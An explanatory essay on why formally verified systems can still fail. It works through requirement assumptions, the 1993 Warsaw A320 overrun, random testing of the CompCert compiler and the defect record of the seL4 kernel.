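# The gap between formally verified properties and the hazards that matter

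## What a formal proof establishes and how a hazard can escape it

Formal verification uses machine-checked mathematical proof to show that a computer program, a chip or another engineered system has a property stated precisely beforehand. Engineers use it in aircraft and railway control, processor design, cryptography and operating systems, where testing leaves too much doubt. A test tries one input, while a proof covers every input that the mathematics describes, and a single 64-bit number can take about 18 billion billion values.

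To prove something about an aeroplane, an engineer describes it in mathematics and proves a theorem about the description. Every result therefore has the form "model M, under assumptions A, has property S". The model may be the full text of a program together with a mathematical meaning for its programming language, or it may be a much simplified state diagram. The assumptions include environment assumptions, which are statements about the world outside the system that the proof takes as true, such as that a sensor delivers a reading every ten milliseconds. The property might be that the program never writes outside its own memory. A and S together make up the specification.

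Some proofs need a person to find the argument. In a proof assistant, such as Isabelle or Rocq (formerly Coq), that person writes the proof and a small core program checks each inference. This works for almost any property that can be stated mathematically, but it is laborious, and a proof about a large program can take years of work.

An automatic solver searches for values that make a logical formula true. To prove a property, an engineer gives the solver a formula that is true only for values that violate the property. If the solver establishes that no such values exist, the property holds. If it finds some, the engineer has a counterexample to study. On hard formulas the search can take too long to be practical, which tempts people to choose properties that the solver can finish checking.

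Model checking automatically searches every state of a model for a violation of a property. When the search finds one, the engineer gets the sequence of steps that leads to it. Each extra yes-or-no variable can double the number of states, so engineers simplify the model until the search is feasible, and each simplification can make the model a less accurate description of the real system.

All of these methods depend on a trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for the proof to apply but that nobody has proved correct, such as the processor, the boot code or the proof tool. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof, publish a list of their proof's assumptions.

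### From the theorem to the world

People who rely on a system rarely care about S for its own sake. They want to prevent a hazard H, a state or event that can lead to harm, such as an aircraft on the runway that cannot brake or a patient's records on a stranger's screen. Concluding from the proof that H will never occur requires four conditions that the proof does not establish: the real system behaves as M does, the world satisfies A, A and S together rule out H, and S does not hold merely because the situation it describes never comes up in M. A hazard can escape the proof if any of these conditions fails.

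A hazard can arise in an *unproved part*, a component that the proof does not cover. Even if the program is correct, a memory chip can flip a bit, or a device driver that nobody modelled can overwrite the program's data.

A hazard can escape a formal proof when the proof relies on a *false assumption* about the world. The theorem is still valid, but it does not apply to the actual world.

A hazard can escape a proof through a *wrong or missing property*, where the specification permits the hazard. Suppose engineers prove that a train's doors never open while the train is moving. The proof doesn't prevent the doors from opening on the side without a platform when the train is stopped, so a passenger could still step out there.

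A proof can also be a *vacuous pass*, meaning that the property holds only because the situation it describes never arises in the model. For example, if a modeling error keeps the train from ever stopping, then "Whenever the train stops, the doors open within two seconds" is true of the model, because logic counts "whenever P, then Q" as true when P never happens. Contradictory assumptions also make properties pass vacuously, and they do so for every property, since anything follows from a contradiction. A vacuous pass usually comes from a mistake in the model or the assumptions, so it overlaps with the other ways a hazard can escape a proof. It deserves its own name because the tool still reports success, and rereading the property will not expose the problem. Hardware engineers have built checks to catch it.

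This is why engineers separate verification from validation. Formal verification determines whether M meets S, given A. Validation uses field trials, accident records, measurements and discussions with domain experts, rather than proof, to check that the specification states what is needed in the real world.

### Domain knowledge, specification and requirement

In the 1990s, the software researchers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave worked out an account of how a specification connects to the world. In their account, requirements describe the world outside the computer. For example, the customer for a lift wants the car to come when someone presses a button. The computer can only read sensors and switch a motor, so whether the car comes also depends on how the sensors, motor and shaft behave.

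Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, wrote this as an entailment. With W for domain knowledge (he used E, for environment), it reads

W, S ⊢ R

where R is the requirement, S is the specification of the machine, and the symbol ⊢ means that one can deduce what stands on its right from what stands on its left. Jackson insisted that R must follow "with no further knowledge of the environment": whatever the argument needs about the world has to be in W, in writing. He and Zave used "specification" for the machine's behaviour alone and kept W separate, whereas in the M, A, S scheme the assumptions form part of the specification. The substance is the same. W does the work of the environment assumptions, and R is the statement that the hazard does not occur.

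A small example shows how much a proof can depend on W. Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, designed the controller for a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. One requirement is that entries never exceed payments, but the controller cannot detect an entry. It receives one signal when a coin drops and another when a visitor pushes the barrier to an intermediate position, after which the barrier turns by itself and carries the visitor in. The controller also cannot make anyone pay, because it can only lock and unlock the barrier.

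The controller's duties follow from facts about the turnstile. Pushes and entries alternate, so entries can never outnumber pushes, and it is enough to keep pushes from outnumbering coins. A locked barrier cannot move to the intermediate position. Hydraulic damping puts at least 750 milliseconds between a push and the entry that follows, and at least 10 more pass before the next push. When pushes equal coins, the controller therefore must not unlock the barrier, and if the barrier is already unlocked, it must lock it within 760 milliseconds. Waiting for part of that time is better than locking at once, because another coin may arrive and make locking unnecessary.

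If the damper wears out and the next visitor can push after 500 milliseconds, a controller that locks after 700 still meets its specification, but the visitor gets in free. No proof about the controller would reveal this, because the specification's 760-millisecond limit was based on the damper's behavior.

Jackson thought that W would always be the weak side, because engineers build computers so that a formal description of them is reliable for practical purposes, whereas any general statement about the physical world may have an unlimited number of exceptions. Axel van Lamsweerde, a requirements researcher, distinguished the laws of nature in W, which always hold, from "domain hypotheses", such as that nobody uses a handbrake below –50 °C, which do not always hold and so deserve more scrutiny. His running example in *From Worlds to Machines* is a controller that releases a car's handbrake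 when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that the driver wants to leave. Engines also speed up when the air conditioner starts, so a controller that correctly followed this rule would release the brake of a parked car on a warm day.

### Lufthansa flight 2904

A similar inference, from sensor readings to what was happening in the world, went wrong at Warsaw on 14 September 1993. Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 with 70 people on board, ran off the end of the runway in heavy rain, struck an embankment and burned. One passenger and one pilot died.

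According to the official accident report, which the University of Bielefeld (1996) put online in transcription, the aircraft had three means of slowing down: ground spoilers (wing panels that rise to reduce lift), engine thrust reversers and wheel brakes. Once selected by the crew, the spoilers extended only if the shock absorber on each main landing gear carried at least 6,300 kg, or if the wheels on both gears were turning faster than 72 knots. The reversers deployed only if both gears were under that load, whatever the wheel speed. The crew could not override either condition. There was good reason for the reverser interlock, since reverse thrust in the air is catastrophic.

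In Jackson and Zave's terms, two requirements were in tension here. Spoilers and reversers must not deploy in flight, but they must deploy when the aircraft is on the runway and the crew calls for them. The same S had to satisfy both requirements, and each depended on a different assumption in W. The first depended on "if both struts carry the load, or both sets of wheels are spinning, the aircraft is on the ground". The second depended on the converse, "if the aircraft is on the ground, both struts will very soon carry the load, or both sets of wheels will spin". During the landing, the first assumption held throughout but the second did not.

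The crew had heard a warning of windshear, a sudden change of wind along the approach, and had added about 20 knots to their speed, as the airline's manual allowed. They came down banked to the right to counter the crosswind. The right gear touched down at 15:33:48, 770 metres past the start of a 2,800-metre runway, at an airspeed of 151.5 knots. The investigators would have expected about 130 knots for the aircraft's weight of some 58.9 tonnes, and the wings were still carrying much of that weight. The spoilers and reversers began to work only after the left strut registered its load, at 15:33:57 and 1,525 metres down the runway. The *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report* attribute the delay of "about 9 seconds" to a very light touchdown that did not compress the left strut enough.

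The wheel brakes took about four seconds more to engage. The investigators' account is inconsistent about the condition that triggered them. In the narrative, the brakes depended on a wheel speed of 72 knots, but the system description contradicts this and gives a threshold of 0.8 of a reference speed that the brake computer calculates.

At the report's average deceleration of about 2.1 metres per second squared, the aircraft would have needed roughly 1,500 metres to stop from 154 knots over the ground, its speed when the left strut registered, and it had 1,275 metres of runway left. From 170 knots, its speed at first touch nine seconds earlier, it would have needed about 1,800 metres and had 2,030. This comparison overstates the benefit of braking from first touch, because tyres grip poorly while the wings still hold the aircraft up, and the runway was wet enough for aquaplaning. Even so,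 the nine-second delay looks long enough to have made the difference between stopping on the runway and overrunning it.

According to O'Reilly's software-engineering textbook chapter *Reliability requirements*, the inquiry showed that the braking software had operated according to its specification. The lesson is the same whether or not anyone had formally verified that software. The spoiler rule has four yes-or-no inputs, which are load and wheel speed, each on the left and right. Of the 16 possible combinations, 7 extend the spoilers and 9 keep them down. A model checker could run through all 16 in an instant and confirm that a program follows the rule. Flight 2904 spent nine seconds in one of the combinations that keep the spoilers down, and the program kept them down as the rule required.

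Which of the four routes this was depends on what the designers had written down. If they had written that an aircraft on the ground soon loads both struts, the fault was a false assumption. If they hadn't, the fault was a missing property, because the specification permitted an aircraft to be on the runway with its spoilers and reversers locked out. The aircraft behaves identically in both cases, but the difference matters to an assessor, the person who judges whether the evidence for safety is good enough. The assessor can show a written assumption to a test pilot, who might well point out that people land on one wheel in a crosswind, but can't do this with an unwritten one.

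The commission named the crew's decisions as the cause of the accident. The crew landed late and fast, with a tailwind well above the permitted 10 knots, when they could still have abandoned the landing. The commission listed the design features second, as a factor that also affected the crew's actions. But the crew's errors and the failed assumption in the braking logic were linked by the weather. The weather that made the pilots fly fast and touch down on one side first also wet the runway, so the logic held back the spoilers and reversers on the kind of landing that needed them early.

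### The limit that arithmetic sets

However good the proof, the chance of the hazard depends on the other links. Whenever H occurs, either an assumption has failed, or an unproved part has failed, or both held and H occurred anyway. The probability of H therefore cannot exceed the sum of the three:

P(H) ≤ P(an assumption fails) + P(an unproved part fails) + P(H although both hold)

The bound holds whether or not the failures are independent, which matters after Warsaw. The last term is zero when a perfect proof covers an adequate property, but it stays above zero when the property is wrong or missing. If the assumptions contradict one another, no world can satisfy them, so the first term equals one and the bound is useless.

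Now put in numbers. Civil aviation commonly asks that a catastrophic failure occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can show that by testing one aircraft, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years, and this is a large part of the appeal of proof. Suppose the proof is flawless and the hardware never breaks, but one environment assumption fails once in 10,000 hours. The bound is then

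1/10,000 + 0 + 0 = 0.0001 per hour

and the claim needs 0.000000001. The two differ by a factor of 100,000. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, the assumption would fail about 300 times a year, while the claim allows the fleet one catastrophe in some 330 years. More work on the proof cannot change this, because the term it could reduce is already zero.

The true rate may be far below the bound, since most failures of an assumption may do no harm. Many aircraft touch down on one wheel first and stop comfortably. But to claim a rate of one in a billion on those grounds, someone has to show that at most one in 100,000 failures of the assumption leads to the hazard. The evidence for this has to come from flight records, simulation or a second, independent safeguard, because the proof covers only the hours in which the assumption holds.

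The risks from a proof's assumptions also add up. If a proof rests on ten assumptions and the system is allowed one failure in a billion hours, each assumption can fail on average no more than once in ten billion hours, and even that leaves no room for failures in the unproved parts.

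## CompCert: random testing of a proved compiler

A proof about a program's source code applies to the running program only if the compiler translated the source correctly. The hazard is silent miscompilation, in which the compiler reports no error but produces a program that does something the source does not allow. Correct source code can still be miscompiled, so care in writing it cannot remove this hazard.

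CompCert is a C compiler designed to rule out miscompilation. Xavier Leroy and his colleagues at Inria, the French national institute for computing research, first released it in 2008 and wrote most of it in the proof assistant Coq. Most operating systems and much embedded software are written in C. In *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) state CompCert's theorem in words: if compilation succeeds and the source program never runs into undefined behaviour, the resulting assembly code has the same observable behaviour as the source.

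Assembly code is the readable form of machine instructions, and observable behaviour is how the program interacts with the outside world, such as by printing. The 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, including signed integer overflow. A program that does one of these things may do anything afterwards, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The standard also leaves some choices to the compiler, such as the order in which it evaluates a function's arguments, and in these cases the compiled program shows one of the behaviours the source allows. The theorem applies only when compilation succeeds, so a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it vacuously.

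In early 2011 the proof covered the middle of the compiler. Unproved front-end code read the source text, worked out the type of each expression and built a tree representing the program. A chain of passes, each listed with its own correctness proof in CompCert's documentation, then translated the tree into a data structure describing the assembly program. Unproved code printed this structure as text, which an ordinary assembler and linker turned into an executable. The proof had started from the tree only since version 1.8, in September 2010. Before that, according to CompCert's changelog (2025), it started from a simpler form of C called Clight, and unproved code inserted the conversions between number types that C performs implicitly.

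### Three years of random programs

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested CompCert and ten other C compilers with Csmith, their generator of random C programs. A random program is a useful test only if the C standard gives it a single meaning, because correct compilers may otherwise produce different results. As it generates a program, Csmith therefore tracks where every pointer may point, discards fragments that might read and change a variable in an order the standard leaves open, and wraps arithmetic in functions that prevent overflow. The finished program prints a checksum computed from the final values of its global variables.

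The testers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the executables and compared the checksums. If one checksum differed from the rest, they suspected the compiler that had produced it, so they never had to work out the right answer. This method would miss a mistake common to all the compilers, but the testers never saw even two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output.

In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC, two widely used open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others. One version of GCC replaced the test "x divided by −1 does not equal 1" with "false", although it is true when x is 0. GCC had wrongly detected an overflow while checking whether it could simplify the expression. At least 124 of the 281 bugs in GCC and LLVM were in the middle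 end, the part that rewrites a program to make it faster.

### The faults in CompCert

The first silent miscompilation that the group found in CompCert, in version 1.6 for PowerPC processors, was in a one-line function that returns the result of `-1 <= (1 && x)`. C evaluates `1 && x` to 0 or 1, so the function should always return 1, but the compiled code returned 0. It compared the two sides as unsigned numbers, which turns −1 into 4,294,967,295. This bug and five others like it were in an unproved part of the front end. CompCert's correctness theorem remained true, because the proved passes faithfully translated a program that already contained the wrong comparison.

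Leroy rewrote the front end for version 1.7, released at the end of March 2010. Two weeks later, his *Update for 1.7.1* (xleroy, 2010) listed five bugs fixed in the new code, including a missing conversion of some return values and a wrong simplification of C's "and" and "or". In September, version 1.8 extended the proof to cover the implicit conversions, a change that Yang and colleagues attribute partly to their bug reports.

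Two more bugs came from CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor. A function reserves working memory by moving an address called the stack pointer downwards. The instruction for this stores the distance in 16 bits, which can hold values from −32,768 to 32,767. For a function that needed a lot of memory, CompCert produced a distance of −44,432. Its formal model of the processor wrongly set no limit on the width of the distance field, so the proof allowed an instruction that does not exist. The assembler rejected the instruction, as CompCert's developers had expected it to do with values out of range. An assembler that kept only the lowest 16 bits would have turned −44,432 into +21,104, and the function would have overwritten memory belonging to its callers.

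The testers also made CompCert crash a handful of times. The theorem permits this because it covers only successful compilations, so these bugs fall under "wrong or missing property." Their consequences are mild because an engineer notices a compiler crash at once.

After these repairs, the group tested the version of CompCert then under development for about six CPU-years and, as of early 2011, had found no wrong-code errors. CompCert was the only compiler in the study with this result. The middle-end bugs they had found in every other compiler were absent from CompCert, where a proof covered those passes.

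### What was still trusted in 2022

Leroy's group kept extending the proof to more of the compiler. According to the project site, CompCert gained a proved parser in 2014 and a proved type checker in 2015, and its proof began to cover separately compiled files in 2016. Until November 2021, CompCert used unproved code to translate bit fields, which pack several small values into one machine word. Bit fields repeatedly caused bugs, and in 2018 the developers were still fixing wrong code that the compiler generated for data structures with several of them.

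Monniaux and Boulmé examined what CompCert's proof relies on but does not verify. They worried little about Coq itself. Coq's developers have found about one critical bug a year, but such a bug could make CompCert miscompile a program only if CompCert's developers had hit it by accident and used it to prove something false without noticing. Monniaux and Boulmé also knew of no miscompilation caused by the tool that translates the Coq code into OCaml, the language from which CompCert is built.

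They found bugs at both ends of the compiler. At the front, a bug in the unproved pass that simplifies the tree and adds types made CompCert look up the wrong one of two variables with the same name and reserve three bytes for an array that needed four. But most of the bugs were in the last step, where unproved code expands shorthand instructions, such as "copy this block of memory", and prints the result. On four families of processors, the expansion for copying memory contained a wrong test for whether two registers were the same, which made CompCert silently produce wrong code. Its developers fixed this in 2021. Another bug printed the operands of certain multiply-and-add instructions in the wrong order. It survived because CompCert used those instructions only when a programmer asked for them explicitly. Monniaux and Boulmé thought that ordinary systematic testing of every case would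 catch such faults.

Some errors were in the model of the processor, where a proof cannot expose them. The expansions use spare registers for scratch work, and the model must list the registers that each shorthand instruction overwrites. On three families of processors the lists were incomplete. Apparently no wrong code resulted, because CompCert kept no lasting data in the unlisted registers. But if a developer had added a common optimisation that leaves a function's return address in its register, every proof would still have gone through, and some compiled functions would have lost the address to return to. In 2019 the developers corrected two more errors in their processor models, one about register 0 on PowerPC and one about a flag that x86 processors set when they compare floating-point numbers. According to CompCert's changelog, the compiled code was correct in both cases although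 the proof used the wrong specification.

CompCert's developers have continued to fix bugs. In May 2024 they corrected a wrong subtraction instruction that CompCert used to reserve stack memory under Windows. In February 2026, CompCert 3.17 fixed the front end's treatment of case values in C's "switch" statement, some errors in compile-time arithmetic, and the use of addressing modes that 64-bit ARM processors do not support. The front-end errors were in unproved parts. The addressing error resembles the PowerPC one from 2011, although it could have come from either the processor model or the unproved expansion.

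AbsInt, the company that sells CompCert, advertises in its factsheet *CompCert C Compiler* (2025) a proof that guarantees "the absence of compiler bugs". That is more than this record supports, because the memory-copying bug was a compiler bug and caused silent miscompilation. AbsInt also sells Valex, a tool that, for some processors, compares the finished binary with CompCert's output, so users need to trust the assembler and linker less. People outside the laboratory now rely on CompCert. In March 2026 it qualified for use on an onboard computer of the ATR 42 and 72 airliners. According to the project site, this was the first time that developers of critical avionics software could count their use of a compiler towards certification.

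### How much the clean runs prove

Regehr, one of the Utah testers, later ran a million random programs through CompCert 2.0 and another million through version 2.1 with a new optimisation switched on. He found no CompCert miscompilations in either run. He compared it with GCC and Clang, LLVM's C compiler, both with their optimisers off. GCC miscompiled one program in the first run, and neither GCC nor Clang failed in the second.

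A clean run of a million leaves room for rare failures. If CompCert miscompiled a fraction p of such programs, the chance of seeing no failure in a million would be

(1 − p)^1,000,000 ≈ e^(−1,000,000p)

which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3 in a million. The run therefore supports a claim of fewer than about 3 failures per million random programs. On this measure, unoptimised GCC and Clang did nearly as well. Regehr preferred CompCert because it generates faster code than they do without their optimisers, and he expected them to miscompile a few programs in a million with their optimisers on. That is an argument for proof where optimisation is concerned, and the earlier counts of middle-end bugs support it.

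The figure applies only to programs like those that Csmith generates. In 2011 Csmith did not generate strings, dynamic memory allocation, floating-point numbers, unions, recursion or function pointers (variables that hold a function's address). Some of these omissions coincided with weak points in the proof. Until July 2012, CompCert's proof took the properties of floating-point arithmetic as axioms. The error about floating-point comparisons followed in 2019, and in 2020 the developers fixed a rounding error in converting 64-bit integers to floating-point numbers on PowerPC and ARM.

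Until version 1.9, in August 2011, CompCert's formal semantics of C treated every call through a function pointer as undefined behaviour. The correctness theorem excludes programs with undefined behaviour, so it guaranteed nothing about any program that made such a call. Comparing the outputs of compiled programs could not have revealed this kind of gap, because the compiler might well have handled the calls correctly. Brian Campbell, who reported the omission, had also suggested turning the formal semantics into an interpreter, so that people could run programs on it and see what behaviour it gave them.

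The study does not show how often proofs miss failures, because it covers only one proved compiler and the testers spread their effort unevenly. They stopped testing most of the commercial compilers after finding a few bugs in each, but they used about six CPU-years on CompCert. CompCert's six front-end bugs out of 325 are therefore weak evidence of how reliable it was compared with the rest. Counts of user-reported bugs are also hard to compare, because far more people use GCC.

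Monniaux and Boulmé concluded that none of the problems found in CompCert lay in its verified parts. This is strong evidence that the proof checking works, but it is partly true by definition. If proved code misbehaves because the description of C or of the processor is wrong, the fault counts against the description, which belongs to the trusted part. For example, CompCert can replace a function's last call with a jump to save stack memory, and this optimisation has a proof. In 2023 the developers nevertheless had to disable it in functions that take a variable number of arguments, because the list of arguments could cease to exist while the program still needed it. The proof was presumably sound, but the model of memory it relied on probably left out where those arguments are stored.

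## seL4: the defect record of a proved operating-system kernel

CompCert's proof takes the C program it compiles as given, whereas seL4 is a C program with its own proof. seL4 is an operating-system kernel, which divides a computer's memory and processor time among other programs. A fault in it can therefore let one program read or overwrite another's data, or stop the whole machine.

seL4 is a microkernel, meaning that its designers moved device drivers, file systems and most other services out of the kernel and into ordinary programs. The kernel itself schedules threads, passes messages and controls access to memory. A program can use a piece of memory, or communicate with another program, only if it holds a capability for it, which is a token that the kernel stores and checks. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) puts the kernel at about 8,700 lines of C and 600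 lines of assembly.

The Trustworthy Systems group, now at UNSW Sydney, created seL4. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the main proof was complete on 29 July 2009, when it no longer contained any "sorry", the marker for a theorem that still lacks a full proof.

### From security properties to machine code

The central theorem is functional correctness, the property that a program does exactly what its specification describes. The abstract specification describes what each request to the kernel does to the kernel's state, and leaves out how the code does it. The developers proved in Isabelle that the C code never does anything the specification does not allow. For some processors, a set of automatic tools extends the result to the machine code:

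behaviours(machine code) ⊆ behaviours(C code) ⊆ behaviours(specification)

If no behaviour of the specification lets a program change data without authorisation, no behaviour of the machine code does either. The developers could therefore prove this property, called integrity, for the short specification and know that it also held for the code. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, they also proved availability (one program cannot interfere with another's access to resources) and confidentiality (one program cannot learn another's information without authorisation).

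The last step handles miscompilation differently from CompCert. The developers use an ordinary compiler, and the tools check that the machine code it produced for this one program matches the C code. A user who builds the kernel with the required settings does not have to trust the compiler or the linker.

The security theorems apply only to correctly configured systems. Integrity between two components requires that neither has write access to the other. Confidentiality holds between the kernel's scheduling domains, which run in separate time slots, but not between arbitrary threads. A separate proved program can set up the access rights from a written description at startup, but only some configurations support it.

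Many variants of the kernel have no proof. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists the full set of proofs, down to machine code, for the Sabre Lite, a board with a 32-bit Arm processor. The 64-bit Intel and AMD version has only a proof of functional correctness, which excludes the fast path, a shortcut for frequent operations. The proofs don't cover Intel's hardware support for virtual machines. They don't cover the multicore kernel either, so someone who hears that seL4 is verified and builds it for several cores is running an unverified kernel. In 2026 Proofcraft, a company founded by the leaders of the verification, completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm. It also finished the functional correctness proof on RISC-V, an open processor design, for a version of the kernel that handles real-time tasks.

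### The assumptions and the hazards they leave open

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists seven assumptions. Each leaves at least one hazard open:

| The proofs assume that | If this is false |
|---|---|
| the assembly code is correct (about 340 lines on Arm, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel) | one program's register values can end up in another program |
| the hardware works as the formal model predicts | a flipped memory bit can change who has access to what |
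| the code that manages the caches and the translation buffer (the processor's store of recent address translations) is correct and has no effect on the kernel's behaviour | a program can read memory after losing access to it, or a cache operation can crash the kernel |
| the boot code (about 1,200 lines) leaves the kernel in a consistent initial state | the kernel starts in a state that no theorem describes |
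| the developers found every condition under which the kernel's own memory accesses behave normally | the kernel can write to a different place from the one in the proof |
| only the processor and its memory-management unit access memory directly | a misdirected network card can overwrite the kernel |
| the hardware model includes every channel through which information flows (needed for confidentiality only) | a program can learn a secret by timing its own work |

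The assumption about direct memory access puts a heavy burden on anyone who builds a system on seL4. Disk and network hardware commonly reads and writes memory without going through the processor. The seL4 Foundation therefore holds that the drivers for such devices "can and must be formally verified" for the proof to still hold. Hardware that restricts which memory a device can access would help, but none of the verified configurations covers it.

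The foundation argues that an explicit list of assumptions is an advantage, because an engineer deciding whether to trust the system can examine a few small pieces instead of many thousands of lines. On Arm, the assembly and boot code total about 1,540 lines, against about 10,000 lines of verified code. The defects reported since then mostly support this argument, since they were found in areas the list covers. But one of them shows that a briefly stated assumption can depend on a great deal of code.

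### Seventeen years of verified code

The seL4 Foundation claims that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in verified code since the proof was completed in 2009, in "more than 15 years of tests, use, and deployment". It makes the same claim for integrity. It also reports small defects in every class of unverified code that verified configurations contain: hardware assumptions, compiler assumptions and boot code. Unverified configurations have had more defects.

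This is the project's own count, but the project publishes enough detail to check what the count covers. The release notes for versions 13.0.0, 14.0.0 and 16.0.0 list seven defects as security-relevant. Four affected only unverified configurations, and the foundation rated all four critical. The other three came from operations that the proofs assume are correct. One of these was critical and two were of medium severity.

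The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026), dated 22 July, describes the critical defect, which let a program crash the system on 32-bit Arm processors. On these processors, a program can ask the kernel to perform a cache operation on a page of memory, such as writing its cached contents back to main memory. The processor raises a fault if the page is no longer mapped, meaning that its address no longer refers to any physical memory. A program could map a page, unmap the page table through which the processor finds it, and then request a cache operation with its old capability. The kernel didn't check whether the page was still mapped, so the fault occurred inside the kernel and crashed the system. Every earlier version had this defect, including the verified configurations in which the kernel does not run as a hypervisor (a host for virtual machines).

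Functional correctness includes the property that the kernel does not crash, as Sison notes in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (2026). The theorem still held, because it assumed that cache operations have no effect on the kernel's behaviour. The foundation says this is true "if they are used correctly". The C code that calls them is within the proved part, but the proof did not have to check there that they were used correctly. If the model had required the page to be mapped, the proof would presumably have failed at this call and exposed the missing check. CompCert's PowerPC model similarly omitted a limit on the width of a field.

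Two years earlier, version 13.0.0 had fixed a related crash on 64-bit Arm, which occurred when the kernel discarded cached data for a page that was not mapped as writable. The defect existed only in unverified configurations and, according to the release notes, did not affect 32-bit Arm. That was correct for the instruction involved, but another cache operation could still crash the verified 32-bit kernel.

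The second defect from version 16.0.0 concerns the register `PAR_EL1`, which holds the result when an operating system asks the processor to translate an address. The kernel failed to save and restore this register when switching between virtual machines, so one guest operating system could overwrite a value that another was about to read. This needed precise timing and could not affect ordinary programs. The defect reached verified Arm configurations because the proofs assume that switching works.

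The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) describes a defect in how the kernel clears memory. When the kernel reuses a page, it writes zeros over the old contents. On some Arm processors, the zeros went into the cache and then only part of the way to main memory. A program that mapped the same page twice, once through the cache and once directly, could read the old data through the direct mapping. The foundation considered exploitation unlikely because systems should not reuse memory across security boundaries. But it wrote that the defect "breaks functional correctness", in the sense that a cleared page might not yet be clear when read through a direct mapping.

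The foundation's wording describes what a user would see on a real processor, where the same address can have one value in the cache and another in main memory. The claim of no functional correctness defects since 2009 is relative to the proof's model, which leaves out cache consistency. In that model, memory that the kernel has cleared is clear, and the C code was correct.

The defects in unverified configurations were generally worse. Version 16.0.0 also fixed a fault on 64-bit Intel and AMD processors that let a malicious virtual machine and the program managing it, acting together, run arbitrary code inside the kernel, which would give an attacker control of the whole machine. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) describes a fault in the bookkeeping for virtual processors, present since version 4.0.0, that let a program with enough authority crash the kernel. The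 fourth was a null-pointer crash on multicore Arm systems.

Seven defects are too few to estimate a rate, and the comparison is uneven because the unverified configurations contain complicated features such as multicore support and 64-bit virtual machines. Still, the null pointer and the bookkeeping error are ordinary programming mistakes that a proof of functional correctness would be expected to catch, and none of the three defects that the proofs missed is of this kind.

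People have since begun to search the assumed code more systematically. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported two potential problems in the translation-buffer code, neither of which caused wrong behaviour. For version 17.0.0, released later in 2026, the developers audited the code that the proofs do not cover in verified configurations. The seL4 Foundation credited the AI company Anthropic with reporting some of the issues fixed in that release.

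### A wrong behaviour that the proof confirmed

A device driver often needs the physical address of a page so that it can tell the device where to put data. The kernel call `PageGetAddress` returns this address. A kernel reply consists of data words and a separate message-information word, which includes the number of data words.

In the old specification, the step for this call wrote the address into the caller's registers, filled in the message-information word, and then passed an empty list of reply data to the general code that finishes each call. According to the notes for version 13.0.0, the call overwrote the message-information register. This probably happened because the general code then sent its standard reply for an empty list, which indicates that no data arrived.

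In August 2021 Gerwin Klein, one of the proof's original authors, changed the specification to return a list containing the address, so that the general code could build a proper reply. Klein (2021) wrote in *aspec* that the old version "correctly modeled the currently wrong behaviour in C". A companion change corrected the C code. The error was in the specifications for four variants of the kernel, on three processor architectures. The release notes list eight other calls with the same fault, some of them in unverified features.

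A functional correctness proof shows that code matches its specification. Here the specification described a faulty reply and the C code produced it, so the proof succeeded even though the caller got a wrong reply. By the foundation's definition, this is not a functional correctness defect, because the code matched the specification. The fault was in the property that was proved because, in the terms used for Jackson's turnstile, the machine met S, but S did not lead to R.

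Agreement between two descriptions is good evidence of their correctness only when their mistakes are independent. Csmith's testers could rely on that independence when they compared compilers. The seL4 specification and code are not independent, because the proof succeeds only if they match, and copying the code's behaviour into the specification is an easy way to make them match.

Another error suggests that proving a stronger property can expose such mistakes. In some circumstances, the 64-bit Arm kernel undid a change that a virtual-machine manager had made to a timer register. Alison Felizzi found the error, and Ryan Barry found it independently while working on the integrity proof for that architecture. Version 13.0.0 had already added the build configuration for functional correctness on 64-bit Arm, so the specification probably contained the same behaviour. An integrity theorem rules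 out unauthorised changes to data, so it cannot hold for a specification that allows them.

The foundation tests verified code partly for this reason, to confirm that the kernel does what its developers intended as well as what they specified. It also concedes that users may expect things that the proved properties do not capture.

Sison, a verification researcher at UNSW, describes the gap between the specification and the reference manual that application programmers read. Nobody has proved that the specification guarantees the behaviour described in the manual. Such behaviour can be stated precisely in the form "if P holds before the call, Q holds after it". For `PageGetAddress`, Q would be that the reply contains one data word, the physical address of the page, a condition the old specification could not have met.

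Other proofs already rely on promises of this kind. Researchers verified the main loop of Microkit, a library for building systems on seL4, by assuming what the kernel's calls do for the caller. Proving those assumptions is hard because some calls wait for another program. When a program calls `seL4_Recv` and no signal has arrived, the kernel suspends it. Any number of unrelated kernel operations may follow before another program sends the signal that wakes it. The proof has to cover the call's first step, its last step and every possible sequence of operations between them, and show that none of those operations disturbs what the caller can see. In July 2026 Sison described such proofs as almost complete for a few cases.

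### What confidentiality leaves out

The confidentiality theorem covers channels through the kernel's stored data but not timing channels. The foundation acknowledges that the hardware model does not capture every channel, so the theorem rules out leaks only through the channels in the model.

A program can learn a secret through timing without accessing any memory it is forbidden to access. Suppose a spy program shares a processor and its cache with another program, and fills part of the cache with its own data. The other program then runs, and whether it uses memory that occupies the same part of the cache depends on a secret. If it does, it pushes out some of the spy's data. When the spy reads its data again, it can tell from the slow reads which parts of the cache the other program used. Attacks such as Spectre, published in 2018, extract data in this way. An assessor who wants to keep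 secrets from a hostile program therefore cannot rely on the confidentiality proof alone, even on a configuration that the proof covers.

To close these channels, the operating system has to separate the programs' use of the hardware. The seL4 researchers call this time protection. The system can divide the large caches by choosing which memory each program gets. It cannot divide the small caches and other buffers inside each processor core, so it must reset them at every switch between domains. The reset time can depend on what the previous program did, so the kernel must then wait until a fixed time has passed, long enough for the slowest possible switch.

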